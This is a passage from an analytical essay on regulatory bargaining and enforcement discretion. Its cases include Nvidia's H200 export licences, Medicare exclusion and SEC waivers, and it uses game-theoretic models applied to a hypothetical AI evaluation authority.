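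WakeMed's concessions were closely related to the harm, since they concerned false billing. The penalty was more than six times the refund, but that alone does not make it excessive. A penalty has to exceed the gain or cheating would cost nothing, and prosecutors had extrapolated the figure from a random sample of bills. Nobody can tell from the settlement how much of the $8 million reflected the harm and how much reflected the hospital's fear of exclusion.

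A concession can also be too small. When Germany introduced a charge for water pollution in 1976, firms that exceeded their limits owed DM 12 for each extra unit of waste. According to Winter, removing about 90 per cent of a unit cost around DM 80, and industry had lobbied to keep the charge low.

### The case for trading, and its costs

Defenders of these trades often point to their speed. In 2012 the FTC was reviewing a plan by Bosch, the German engineering company, to buy SPX Service Solutions. It also alleged that SPX had broken a promise to license essential patents on fair terms. Bosch agreed to sell a business to save the merger. It also agreed to drop SPX's requests for court orders in the patent disputes, and the FTC announced both results in one press release. Kovacic and Hyman suspect a package deal but cannot prove one. Even if they are right, this looks more like hard bargaining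 than coercion, because the FTC could have pursued the patents without the merger and Bosch's hurry only spared it a second case.

Flexibility is a better defence, because it can justify concessions that a regulator has no right to demand. A pollution agency might enforce the rules leniently on one chimney if the owner cleans up another that the law does not cover. Winter notes that this can cut total pollution more than full enforcement would. Such a trade may count as coercive bargaining and still easily pass the nexus test. Congress can also authorise flexibility, and Kovacic and Hyman accept that it may have done so by writing "public interest" into merger statutes.

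Firms also consent to these deals, often eagerly. Their consent matters when they could comfortably refuse, but it means little when a hospital would close without Medicare. A firm also cannot consent on behalf of the people the restriction protects.

The harms of bargaining mostly build up over time. Winter expects legislators who foresee bargaining to write stricter laws than they want, and firms to exaggerate their costs or even pollute more before talks begin. He also expects small firms to pay for permits that large ones get free, because large firms can afford to sue and can threaten to cut jobs. Under the German bottle agreement, recycling of glass from throw-away bottles rose by half within four years. But large plastic bottles appeared within two years despite the industry's promise, and the market share of throw-away bottles began to climb again after one year.

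Kovacic and Hyman worry more about accountability. Merger reviews rarely reach a court, so agency leaders only have to persuade themselves that their demands are worth making. The resulting rules apply only to firms that happened to merge. The FCC used one merger to make Charter Communications accept conditions on its internet service that did not bind its bigger rivals. An agency's leaders may also disagree about whether they are demanding anything. When Westinghouse bought the broadcaster CBS in the 1990s, the FCC's chairman insisted on linking approval to a pledge of more children's programmes, while three other commissioners wanted to state that the agency was demanding no particular amount.

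Kovacic and Hyman admit that nobody knows how often agencies trade relief for concessions or how well it works. Their cases show that it happens, but they chose those cases to illustrate a problem, and a firm content with its bargain has little reason to publicise it.

### Nvidia's licences to sell chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to avoid strengthening the Chinese military. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, designed the weaker H20 to comply. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling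 such chips to China.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which one think tank rated almost six times as powerful as the H20, and raised the government's share to 25 per cent. Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* reports that officials planned to collect this share as an import tax when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, entered the United States for a security review on their way to China.

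The Commerce Department's export-licensing agency put the policy into effect with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until that January, officials had applied a presumption of denial, which means refusing a licence unless the applicant could overcome it. Now they would judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main terms:

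- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures, including customer screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25 per cent tariff.

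Only exports from the United States get the easier review. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the same chips still face a presumption of denial if a company ships them to China from a third country.

The Chinese government then limited the value of the licences by restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached Chinese buyers in August 2026 under Chinese import licences, and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports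 that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

Whether the 15 per cent deal was a threat or an offer depends on which month it is compared with. It was a threat compared with March 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 without giving up a share of its revenue, but an offer compared with June, when Nvidia could not sell the chip at all. The entitlement test doesn't require choosing a month, because it depends on whether the April halt was justified. If H20 sales endangered American security, a payment did not make them safer. If officials had decided by July that the sales were acceptable, they had no security reason to withhold licences in August.

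Nvidia had a weaker claim to sell the H200, which the controls had kept out of China, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission. For Nvidia the deal was an offer, but it is harder to say whether officials should have made it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the licensing agency, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and officials also thought that withholding all American chips from China would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. If they were right, the old restriction was no longer justified, and they could have lifted it without charging anyone.

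Critics doubt that officials examined the danger closely. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports the House Foreign Affairs Committee's finding that Commerce approved sales of 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. About 272,000 were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But companies had asked for 3.4 million chips, so Commerce did not approve everything.

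Some of the licence terms pass the nexus test better than others. Testing can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the rule allows, and customer screening may keep some chips away from the military, but the 25 per cent payment does neither. The American testing requirement provides a security reason for routing the chips through the United States, but that route also lets the government collect the tariff. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under President Obama, called it "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade".

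It is almost impossible to assess whether the payment is proportionate, because a percentage of sales depends on the price of the chips, not on how dangerous the buyer is. Nvidia would owe the same rate on sales to a supermarket chain and to a military contractor. The payment could be modest for Nvidia and far too small to compensate the public if the chips did strengthen the Chinese military.

The 15 per cent deal fits the definition of coercive bargaining better than the later tariff does. Two companies agreed to pay the government for licences it controlled, although it had no evident right to the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. The tariff is a published measure, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that it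 covers chips with the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. It therefore resembles the barters that Winter found written into legislation, which leave nothing to negotiate, although here the administration, not Congress, set the price. Publishing the terms made the arrangement more open but did not connect the payment more closely to security.

Nvidia did not object to the H200 terms and called them "a thoughtful balance that is great for America". The people export controls protect had no part in the bargain. They did not learn how many chips Commerce had approved, or for whom, until November 2026, when the committee's chairman used his powers under the 2018 Act to publish the figures.

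## How one power produces both leniency and leverage

Nvidia agreed to pay the American government for export licences, while food companies paid nothing for the three decades in which the FDA left Red No. 3 on the market. In both cases officials could decide whether a restriction applied. A small bargaining model helps to explain why such a power sometimes leads to forbearance and sometimes to a trade. It has four quantities:

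- F is the firm's loss if the regulator imposes the restriction.
- N is the regulator's net gain from imposing it, meaning the harm it prevents, as the regulator values it, minus the lawsuits, political complaints and other costs that follow. N can be negative.
- k is what a concession would cost the firm.
- v is what that concession is worth to the regulator.

Suppose that the regulator and the firm deal with each other only once, and that both know all four quantities. If the firm refuses every demand, the regulator must either impose the restriction and gain N, or back down and gain nothing. The threat is credible, meaning that the regulator would carry it out, only if N is positive. If it is, the firm will agree to any concession that costs it less than the restriction (k < F). The regulator will give up the restriction only for a concession worth more to it (v > N), so a deal requires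 both conditions.

If N is negative, the regulator forbears. If N is positive, the regulator and the firm trade when the firm can offer something worth more than N; otherwise, the regulator imposes the restriction. The statute and the official's powers are the same in all three cases.

### Invented numbers for the hypothetical authority

The figures in this example are invented. If the hypothetical evaluation authority barred a model's release for 30 days, the developer would lose $20 million a day in sales, so F is $600 million. The authority values the protection the bar would provide at $50 million more than the trouble of imposing it, so N is $50 million.

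The developer offers stronger safeguards, which would cost it $100 million and be worth $80 million to the authority. The authority accepts them instead of imposing the bar. Compared with the bar, this saves the developer $500 million and leaves the authority $30 million better off.

Now suppose the official instead wants a data centre in a region where the official hopes to run for office. Building there would cost the developer an extra $300 million and would benefit only the official, who values it at $60 million. Since $300 million is less than F and $60 million is more than N, this deal goes through too. The public loses the protection of the bar and gets nothing for it, while the developer spends $300 million to produce a benefit worth a fifth of that. The official would prefer the safeguards if only one concession were possible, but could demand both, because the developer would accept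 their combined cost of $400 million.

The favour is possible because F is twelve times N. When a restriction costs the firm far more than it is worth to the regulator, many bargains are possible, and the two conditions don't require the concession to be related to safety.

Suppose instead that hospitals and government departments are waiting for the model, and that a bar would cause an outcry. Imposing the bar would still prevent some harm, but on balance the authority would lose $200 million, so N is minus $200 million and the authority does not act. A developer that foresees this will skip $100 million of precautions that would have kept the model below the danger threshold. Under an automatic rule, which imposes the restriction without a further decision by an official, the same developer would have compared $100 million with $600 million and taken the precautions.

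But the developer may not know N. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the authority would impose the bar, it expects to lose $150 million by refusing to cooperate, so it will prefer to spend $100 million on safeguards. An authority that would never impose the bar can therefore still benefit from threatening it, until a developer refuses and the authority does not follow through.

### When compliance is no protection

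A developer that has taken every precaution can face the same demand. Suppose the authority mistakenly records an adverse finding against a safe model. The developer is certain to win its appeal, but the appeal takes 30 days, the bar stays in force meanwhile, and the law gives no compensation for lost sales. F is again $600 million, so the developer would pay as much as a guilty one to escape the bar. If the appeal took five days, F would be $100 million, and the official could not get the data centre.

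An authority that honestly believes its mistaken finding has the same N. An official who knows the finding is wrong has less to gain, because barring a safe model protects nobody and losing the appeal would be embarrassing. But the developer cannot know what the official believes. Ally Financial was in a similar position if its former chief executive's account is right, since no court could have vindicated the company before its deadline.

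This possibility weakens the case for leverage as a deterrent. If a developer expects a $300 million demand only after a genuine failure, it has good reason to spend $100 million to avoid one. If it expects the demand whether or not its model is safe, spending on precautions does not reduce what it expects to pay. A regulator's leverage can therefore discourage compliance much as its leniency does.

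### Time inconsistency and reputation

The authority with a negative N faces a problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called time inconsistency in 1977. It wants to promise a bar before the developer decides on its precautions, but no longer wants to keep that promise once the developer has skipped them. Their example is a government that does not want people to build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice. People who expect this will build. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers can do better by following a rule than by choosing the best action at each moment.

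Some developers will take the precautions and fail the test anyway, and a rule would then impose a bar that does more harm than good. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how often precautions fail and how much harm each unnecessary bar does.

An authority's concern for its reputation can sometimes commit it to imposing a bar, as a rule would. Suppose that imposing the bar costs the authority $200 million today but persuades developers to take precautions that it values at $80 million for each later release. Three later releases would make up the loss, or five if the authority discounts the future by a fifth for each release. The threat to impose the bar then becomes credible, even though carrying it out would be a mistake if only the current case mattered.

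Firms can build reputations too. Scholz (1984) argued in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that an agency that tries to look ruthless is likely to provoke firms to fight back. He thought this contest most likely in the first court cases under a new regulation, and compared the agency's problem to the game theorist Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox. A chain with shops in many towns wants to frighten off competitors by starting a price war with the first one. In the last town it has nobody left to frighten, so it will not fight. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows this and is not frightened either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The argument works only if everyone knows which encounter is the last and is sure that the chain dislikes fighting. Regulators and firms are rarely so certain, so reputations can matter in practice,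 but a regulator that expects few further cases has less reason to build one.

### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation of how an agency could get firms to comply while hardly ever fining them. One of his examples was Connecticut. *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a research review by Heyes (2000), reports that officials there issued notices for about 800 pollution violations in an average year. They imposed penalties in only 21 of those cases, averaging $221, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time.

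In Harrington's model, an agency sorts firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines violators there little or nothing, but it moves any violator it catches into the second group, where inspections are frequent and fines are heavy. A firm in the second group can return to the first by passing an inspection, so it has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine and to regain the agency's leniency. Economists call the extra incentive enforcement leverage. Forbearance and leverage are parts of one policy here, because the agency can't threaten to withdraw leniency unless it has been granting it.

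Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students at Purdue University. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a round. Players in the lenient group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50 per cent chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, so a player who thought only about the current round would violate. But a player who passed an inspection there had a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, and after each round there was a 90 per cent chance of another.

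Those chances make complying worthwhile. A player in the strict group who always violated would expect to lose 1,500 in all, while one who complied until released and then violated until caught again would expect to lose about 877. Even so, the second player would spend only about 31 per cent of rounds in the strict group over the long run, and would violate in all the others.

The students behaved roughly as Harrington would have expected, though less consistently. They complied 63 per cent of the time in the strict group and 11 per cent in the lenient group, whereas perfectly rational players would have complied 100 per cent and zero per cent of the time. Field evidence also gives the theory some support. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's study of American pulp and paper mills, which found that mills caught in violation were inspected more often for the next three to six months. They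 also cite Eckert's finding that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a much larger benefit from treating repeat violators more harshly. If regulators of industrial pollution stopped doing so and kept total fines the same, they estimated, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent. Keeping the damage constant without the harsher treatment would require raising fines by 519 per cent. These figures come from a statistical model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner technology, because there was no case of a regulator abandoning this practice to study.

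Some of the compliance that Harrington set out to explain may not have existed. Agencies usually count a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise, and Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by Congress's auditors that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. The results do not always hold without those assumptions.

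Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) explains the same puzzle with trades across different rules instead of across time. Suppose a firm must obey two rules, obeying each costs 15, and the largest fine for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20, and it now obeys one rule instead of none. But a firm that could obey each rule for 5 would have obeyed both, and the same offer leads it to obey only one. The agency usually cannot tell which kind of firm it faces.

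### Scholz's cooperation game

John Scholz, a political scientist, asked why firms don't simply exploit a cooperative regulator. He started from two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent and cut its emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have done, at lower cost. The company sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone. In another district, a company and an agency fought in court over a similar rule for years. Scholz used these cases to construct an example, estimating some of the numbers and inventing others:

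| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million a year; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

Evading saves the firm $1 million whether enforcement is strict or lenient, and the agency gains 25 tons from strict enforcement whether or not the firm complies. If they meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly (bottom right), although both would prefer compliance with lenient enforcement (top left).

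Repeated dealings offer a way out if the agency plays tit for tat, cooperating with every firm that complied in the last round and enforcing strictly against every firm that evaded. Whether the firm responds depends on its discount factor, w, which is the value today of a dollar in the next round. It combines the firm's cost of capital with the chance that there will be a next round. Evading saves the firm $1 million now. To regain the agency's trust, it must then comply for a year under strict enforcement, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. The firm does better by complying if

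w > $1 million saved now / $2 million extra cost later = 0.5

A firm that planned to evade forever would face the same threshold. Scholz estimated that an ordinary industrial company had a w of about 0.8, so all but the most desperate firms should cooperate.

This works only if the agency retaliates against evasion, to discourage it, and forgives firms that reform, so that evaders have a reason to do so. The agency must also care mainly about compliance. In the example, if leniency brought political support that the agency valued at more than 25 tons, the agency would be lenient whatever the firm did, and the firm would evade every time. In the bargaining model, N would become negative.

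An agency can also exploit the firms that cooperate. Scholz imagines an agency that regulates 100 firms and can spend $100 policing each. As firms comply, the agency spends the money it saves on stricter enforcement against all of them. Eventually every firm complies and still faces $100 of scrutiny. No firm dares to rebel alone, because the agency could shift $1 from policing each of the other 99 and spend $199 on the rebel. The threat would not work if the firms rebelled together.

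In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite observed that Scholz implicitly treats regulators and companies as equally powerful. The evidence for tit for tat also comes largely from laboratory games and from political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which matches lasted about 200 rounds. Scholz left testing his model on real agencies for later.

### The enforcement pyramid

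The criminologist John Braithwaite reached a similar conclusion from different premises. He argued that some companies obey the law only when it pays, but that most obey most of the time because it is the law, and that the same executive may act from either motive on different days. Some companies will take advantage of a regulator that relies on persuasion alone, while a regulator that relies mainly on punishment will alienate the responsible companies and spend its time in court. In 1992, Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed these ideas into a theory called responsive regulation.

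The best-known element of responsive regulation is the enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up a level each time a company fails to respond, first to a warning letter, then to a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. When the company reforms, the regulator becomes lenient again. Most cases should end near the bottom because companies know the regulator can impose harsher sanctions.

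Braithwaite thought many agencies lacked the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. If an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it can seldom use that power without causing outrage, so it has little leverage. The hypothetical evaluation authority has the same weakness because it can only bar a model or do nothing. The authority would lose very little by issuing a public warning, so N would be positive and the threat credible. But if the warning cost the developer only $20 million, it would not persuade the developer to spend $100 million on precautions, whereas a six-day suspension costing the developer $120 million might.

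Braithwaite also suggested that very severe powers allow agencies to be gentler. A study of 96 Australian regulators had identified a group he called "Benign Big Guns", including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, which held enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved more compliance than others, and Braithwaite presented the idea as speculation. He also wondered how far a regulator could create an image of invincibility by bluffing.

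Later tests of responsive regulation have had mixed results. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. In a study of Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses managed compliance better, and had better attitudes towards it, when they saw the regulator as both strong and fair. This supports the theory, but only a minority of businesses saw the regulator that way.

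The theory did worse in the Netherlands. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed, interviewed and surveyed inspectors. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles often kept them from using the style that best suited a case. Companies also tended to find inspectors more coercive than they meant to be. If companies cannot tell persuasion from threats, they may not respond to escalation as the pyramid requires.

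The pyramid also requires officials to judge how cooperative a company is, which is vaguer than whether it failed a test. An official who wants an unrelated favour could treat a refusal as uncooperative and move up a step. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, an explanation of the theory on his website, argues that money will corrupt regulation unless a third party, such as a consumer group, takes part. But Heyes concludes that outsiders can make compliance worse when an agency forgives some violations to obtain compliance elsewhere. If private groups sue over the forgiven violations, the agency can no longer deliver the leniency it promised. This is a good reason to involve outsiders before a bargain is made, but it does little to justify keeping the bargain secret.

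### A handful of AI developers

Regulating a few developers has some advantages. Scholz noted that American workplace-safety inspectors, who had a reputation for strictness, each covered about 1,500 sites, while inspectors in California's more cooperative milk and dairy division covered 63 each. The staff of an AI evaluation authority could get to know every developer well. Each developer would also watch how the authority treated the others, so a single decision could establish the authority's reputation.

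Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Cooperation in Scholz's game depends on the firm expecting another round under similar rules. Suppose a developer has a discount factor of 0.8 on financial grounds alone, and sees only a 60 per cent chance that the authority will still have the same powers when it releases its next major model. Its w falls to 0.48, just below the threshold in Scholz's example. The rounds may also differ greatly in value. If being first to market with one model doubled the saving from evasion in that example to $2 million, the next round's $2 million punishment would no longer deter a firm that discounts the future at all.

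Harrington's approach is also a poor fit for frontier AI, because it gets firms in the strict group to comply by letting firms in the lenient group violate. That may be tolerable when each violation adds a little to a river's pollution, but a single model release could be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. An authority overseeing only five developers would have little reason to leave any uninspected.

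A small group of developers could also resist more easily. In Scholz's example, the agency could raise its spending on scrutiny of one resisting firm from $100 to $199 by taking $1 from each of the other 99 firms. With five firms, the same move would raise it only to $104. Five developers could coordinate more easily than 100 factories. If customers had few alternatives, barring even one model could do enough harm to make N negative.

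Finally, the authority may not know who has complied. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator which can only test a model from the outside sees a limited sample of its behaviour, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. If a test wrongly fails a safe model one time in ten, a developer that always complies has a better than even chance of being punished at least once in seven releases. Under tit for tat, it might then retaliate by evading. A regulator that never forgave would do worse still, since it would eventually treat every developer as a habitual offender.

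In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers and a regulator that escalates its interventions step by step. The regulator cannot observe what the models can do, and reacts to published scores, incidents and news coverage. They designed the simulation to study whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret, so it does not show whether escalation works. An authority that ran its own tests would know more than this regulator, but it would still have to decide whether a bad result reflected the model or the sample.

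## Penalties too severe to impose automatically

A legislature that found the hypothetical evaluation authority too timid might lengthen the bar and forbid waivers. Critics of mandatory penalties would expect this to achieve less than the legislature hoped. Someone still has to take the step that triggers the penalty, such as charging a crime or recording a finding, and a harsher penalty gives that person more power. An official may avoid the step because the penalty seems too severe, or threaten to take it to get something else. Both have happened in American health care, securities regulation and criminal law, though not equally often.

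### Exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid

The federal health programmes, chiefly Medicare and Medicaid, are very large customers for hospitals and drug makers. Under *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, the health secretary "shall exclude" from these programmes any person or company convicted of a crime related to the programmes' services, of abusing patients, or of a felony involving health care fraud or controlled drugs. The secretary "may exclude" on seventeen other grounds, some of which don't require a conviction.

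Mandatory exclusion lasts at least five years. The secretary can waive it only for a community's sole doctor or sole source of an essential specialised service, and only if a programme's administrator requests the waiver on the ground that patients would suffer hardship. No court can review the secretary's decision.

The programmes pay for nothing that an excluded provider supplies, orders or prescribes. The health department applied this rule only to those it paid directly, such as hospitals, until it extended the rule to makers of drugs and medical devices in 1998. *The Exclusion Illusion*, a paper by the WilmerHale lawyers Ogden and Cook reproduced on Mondaq, argues that essentially no such manufacturer could survive exclusion. It also argues that making exclusion mandatory moved the decision from the health department, which has to consider patients' access to medicines, to the prosecutors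 who choose the charge.

A prosecutor can get a larger settlement when a conviction would destroy the company. Suppose a drug maker worth $20 billion thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of acquittal. If a conviction would bring a $3 billion fine, the company expects to lose $300 million by going to trial. If a conviction on the same evidence would destroy the company, it expects to lose $2 billion, so it would rather pay $1 billion to settle.

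### Pfizer's subsidiary

Prosecutors have been as anxious as the companies to avoid exclusion. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in what the Justice Department called its largest health care fraud settlement. Among other things, the company had promoted Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns. It was a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., that pleaded guilty to a felony. According to CNN's account, quoted in a Slashdot post by mindbrane in *The Short Arm of the Law*, prosecutors thought that excluding Pfizer itself would probably make it collapse, which would disrupt patients' supply of medicines and hurt shareholders and employees who had no part in the fraud.

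The subsidiary had nothing left to lose from exclusion because it had already pleaded guilty, in April 2007, to offering a kickback. BioSpace's *Pfizer Inc. Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Kickback Violation* reproduces the US Attorney's announcement that this conviction would exclude it permanently. Pfizer's *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ* told investors that the subsidiary had "no operational role" and that its disqualification would not affect any of Pfizer's medicines. According to Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*, the subsidiary was created on the day that Pfizer and federal officials agreed it would plead guilty, presumably in the kickback case.

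Other companies avoided exclusion in similar ways. Mandatory exclusion for felony health care fraud covers only offences committed after August 21, 1996. When Pfizer's Warner-Lambert division pleaded guilty to illegally marketing the drug Neurontin, it admitted guilt "through at least Aug. 20, 1996", although prosecutors alleged that the marketing continued after that. California Healthline's *Ability of Government To Ban Pharmaceutical Companies From Medicare, Medicaid*, which summarises a *USA Today* investigation, also reports that TAP and Bayer pleaded guilty only to acts before August 1996, and that an inactive subsidiary entered the plea for Schering-Plough.

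This leniency may have weakened deterrence. The acting US Attorney in the 2009 case said Pfizer had been breaking the law in its other operations while it was negotiating with his office over Warner-Lambert. The health department's inspector general, Levinson (2011), told the Senate that some hospital systems and drug makers might believe his office would never exclude them, and might treat fines as a cost of doing business.

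His answer was to exclude executives, which does not interrupt anyone's treatment. In 2008 his office excluded three Purdue Frederick executives after they were convicted over the marketing of OxyContin. Ogden and Cook object that the government never showed that the three knew of any wrongdoing. This is a serious objection if exclusion is meant as a punishment, but a weaker one if the aim is to make executives look for fraud in their own companies. In that case, though, an executive who looked and missed the fraud should have a defence, and the inspector general's guidance did not guarantee one.

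### What firms give to avoid exclusion

A company that settles often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general's office. As HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements* explains, the company accepts obligations, typically for five years, and the office agrees not to seek the company's exclusion. Pfizer's 2009 agreement required an outside reviewer and annual certifications by senior executives and directors. These terms concern fraud and compliance, so they easily meet the nexus test.

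It is less clear that corporate integrity agreements work. Pfizer was already under one when it signed its 2009 agreement, and it signed another in 2018 alongside a new settlement (HHS OIG, *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, 2018), though nobody knows how it would have behaved without them.

The office publishes how it resolves civil fraud settlements, in which exclusion is optional. For 2022, HHS OIG's *Fraud Risk and Heightened Scrutiny* gives these figures:

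| Outcome | Settlements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 11 | 4% |
| Heightened scrutiny (monitoring without an agreement) | 1 | under 1% |
| Integrity agreement | 37 | 15% |
| No further action | 193 | 78% |
| Release after the firm reported itself | 6 | 2% |

In most of these cases, the office neither excluded the firm nor asked it to change how it was run. If the office had used its leverage whenever it could, it would have obtained more integrity agreements. Firms can also refuse these agreements. When CVS settled a billing case in November 2025, an official quoted by the Justice Department noted that the company had not agreed to one.

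The figures do not show how much the threat of exclusion added to each settlement. Ogden and Cook's best evidence is the case of TAP Pharmaceutical Products, which paid $875 million over free drug samples that doctors had billed to the government. Prosecutors then tried TAP employees on the same grounds, and the jury acquitted all eight whose cases it decided. This suggests that TAP might have won at trial too, although a jury that doubts any one salesman meant to defraud the government could still convict the company.

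Stryker Biotech, another of their cases, weakens their claim that no rational company can risk a trial. The company faced felony charges over its promotion of two products and went to trial. Defence lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had not spoken to any of the doctors the company had supposedly deceived, and soon afterwards the government dropped the felony charges in exchange for a misdemeanour plea and a fine.

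Making exclusion harsher could push more cases towards lesser charges. In 2010, Congress passed a provision that lawyers read as extending exclusion from a subsidiary to the company that controlled it, which would have ended arrangements like Pfizer's. The lawyer Corey Roush predicted in 340B Informed's *Small Provision in Health Care Reform Law Could Have a Big Effect* (2010) that felony pleas would become "virtually impossible to negotiate" and that prosecutors would accept civil or misdemeanour settlements instead.

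### Regulation by settlement

When firms are too afraid to go to trial, courts rarely get to decide what the law requires. Ogden and Cook complain that drug companies have to learn the rules from plea agreements and settlements. They note that in 1992 the inspector general's office declined to define "related to the delivery of an item or service", a phrase that determines which crimes lead to mandatory exclusion, because it preferred to judge each conviction separately.

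Turk's *Regulation by Settlement* describes the same development in finance and traces it to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which went bankrupt immediately after a criminal conviction over its work for Enron. Companies began to speak of a "corporate death penalty" and became even less willing to fight a case, whatever its merits. Prosecutors were also uneasy, because innocent employees and shareholders had suffered. They began to offer deferred prosecution agreements, under which they either file no charge or do not pursue it as long as the company keeps to the terms. Another Pharmacia subsidiary signed one in 2007, for $15 million.

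Turk argues that agencies now use such settlements to make policy. An agency settles with several firms in the same industry in quick succession, often on a novel reading of the law, and other firms change their practices to avoid being next. His examples are foreign bribery, mortgage-backed securities and the rigging of financial benchmarks. The agency does not have to consult the public, as it would before issuing a rule, and courts review the settlements lightly or not at all.

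He does not think this is always bad. Settlements let regulators keep up with firms that change their behaviour to avoid existing rules, but they also leave the law unclear and can encourage agencies to overreach. He would rather have officials elsewhere in the executive branch supervise settlements than give judges more power over them. That might catch an agency that overreaches on its own initiative, but not one doing what the administration wants.

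### Waivers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

Securities law imposes the penalty automatically, and the regulator exercises discretion afterwards. A court injunction, a criminal conviction or an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can disqualify a firm from certain privileges, even if the firm agreed to the order in a settlement. The firm may lose the right to raise money privately without a full registration, or its status as a "well-known seasoned issuer", which lets large companies sell securities with less delay. It may also be barred from certain investment roles. Choe and Statucki, in *What Remedies Under New Admin's SEC Could Look Like*, quote the law professor Urska Velikonja, who calls the lost exemptions "some of the most cost-effective options for raising external capital".

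The SEC can waive a disqualification if the firm shows "good cause", and it has delegated many of these decisions to its staff. In 2015 its chair, Mary Jo White, said the staff looked at whether the firm could act responsibly and lawfully in future. According to LexBlog's *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers* (2015), she promised that the SEC would refuse a waiver to a firm of any size if the misconduct showed that the firm should not be in a line of business.

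Winters (2026), in *Reframing the SEC's Disqualification Waiver Decision-Making Process To Protect the Public Interest*, finds that many waiver recipients had broken securities or criminal law before, and that SEC staff often granted waivers at about the time that large repeat offenders settled their cases. This looks like forbearance towards powerful firms, but a list of waivers cannot prove it, because a large bank would need more waivers even from an impartial agency. It employs more people who might break the law and uses the exemptions more often. A test for forbearance should compare large and small firms that asked for a waiver after similar misconduct.

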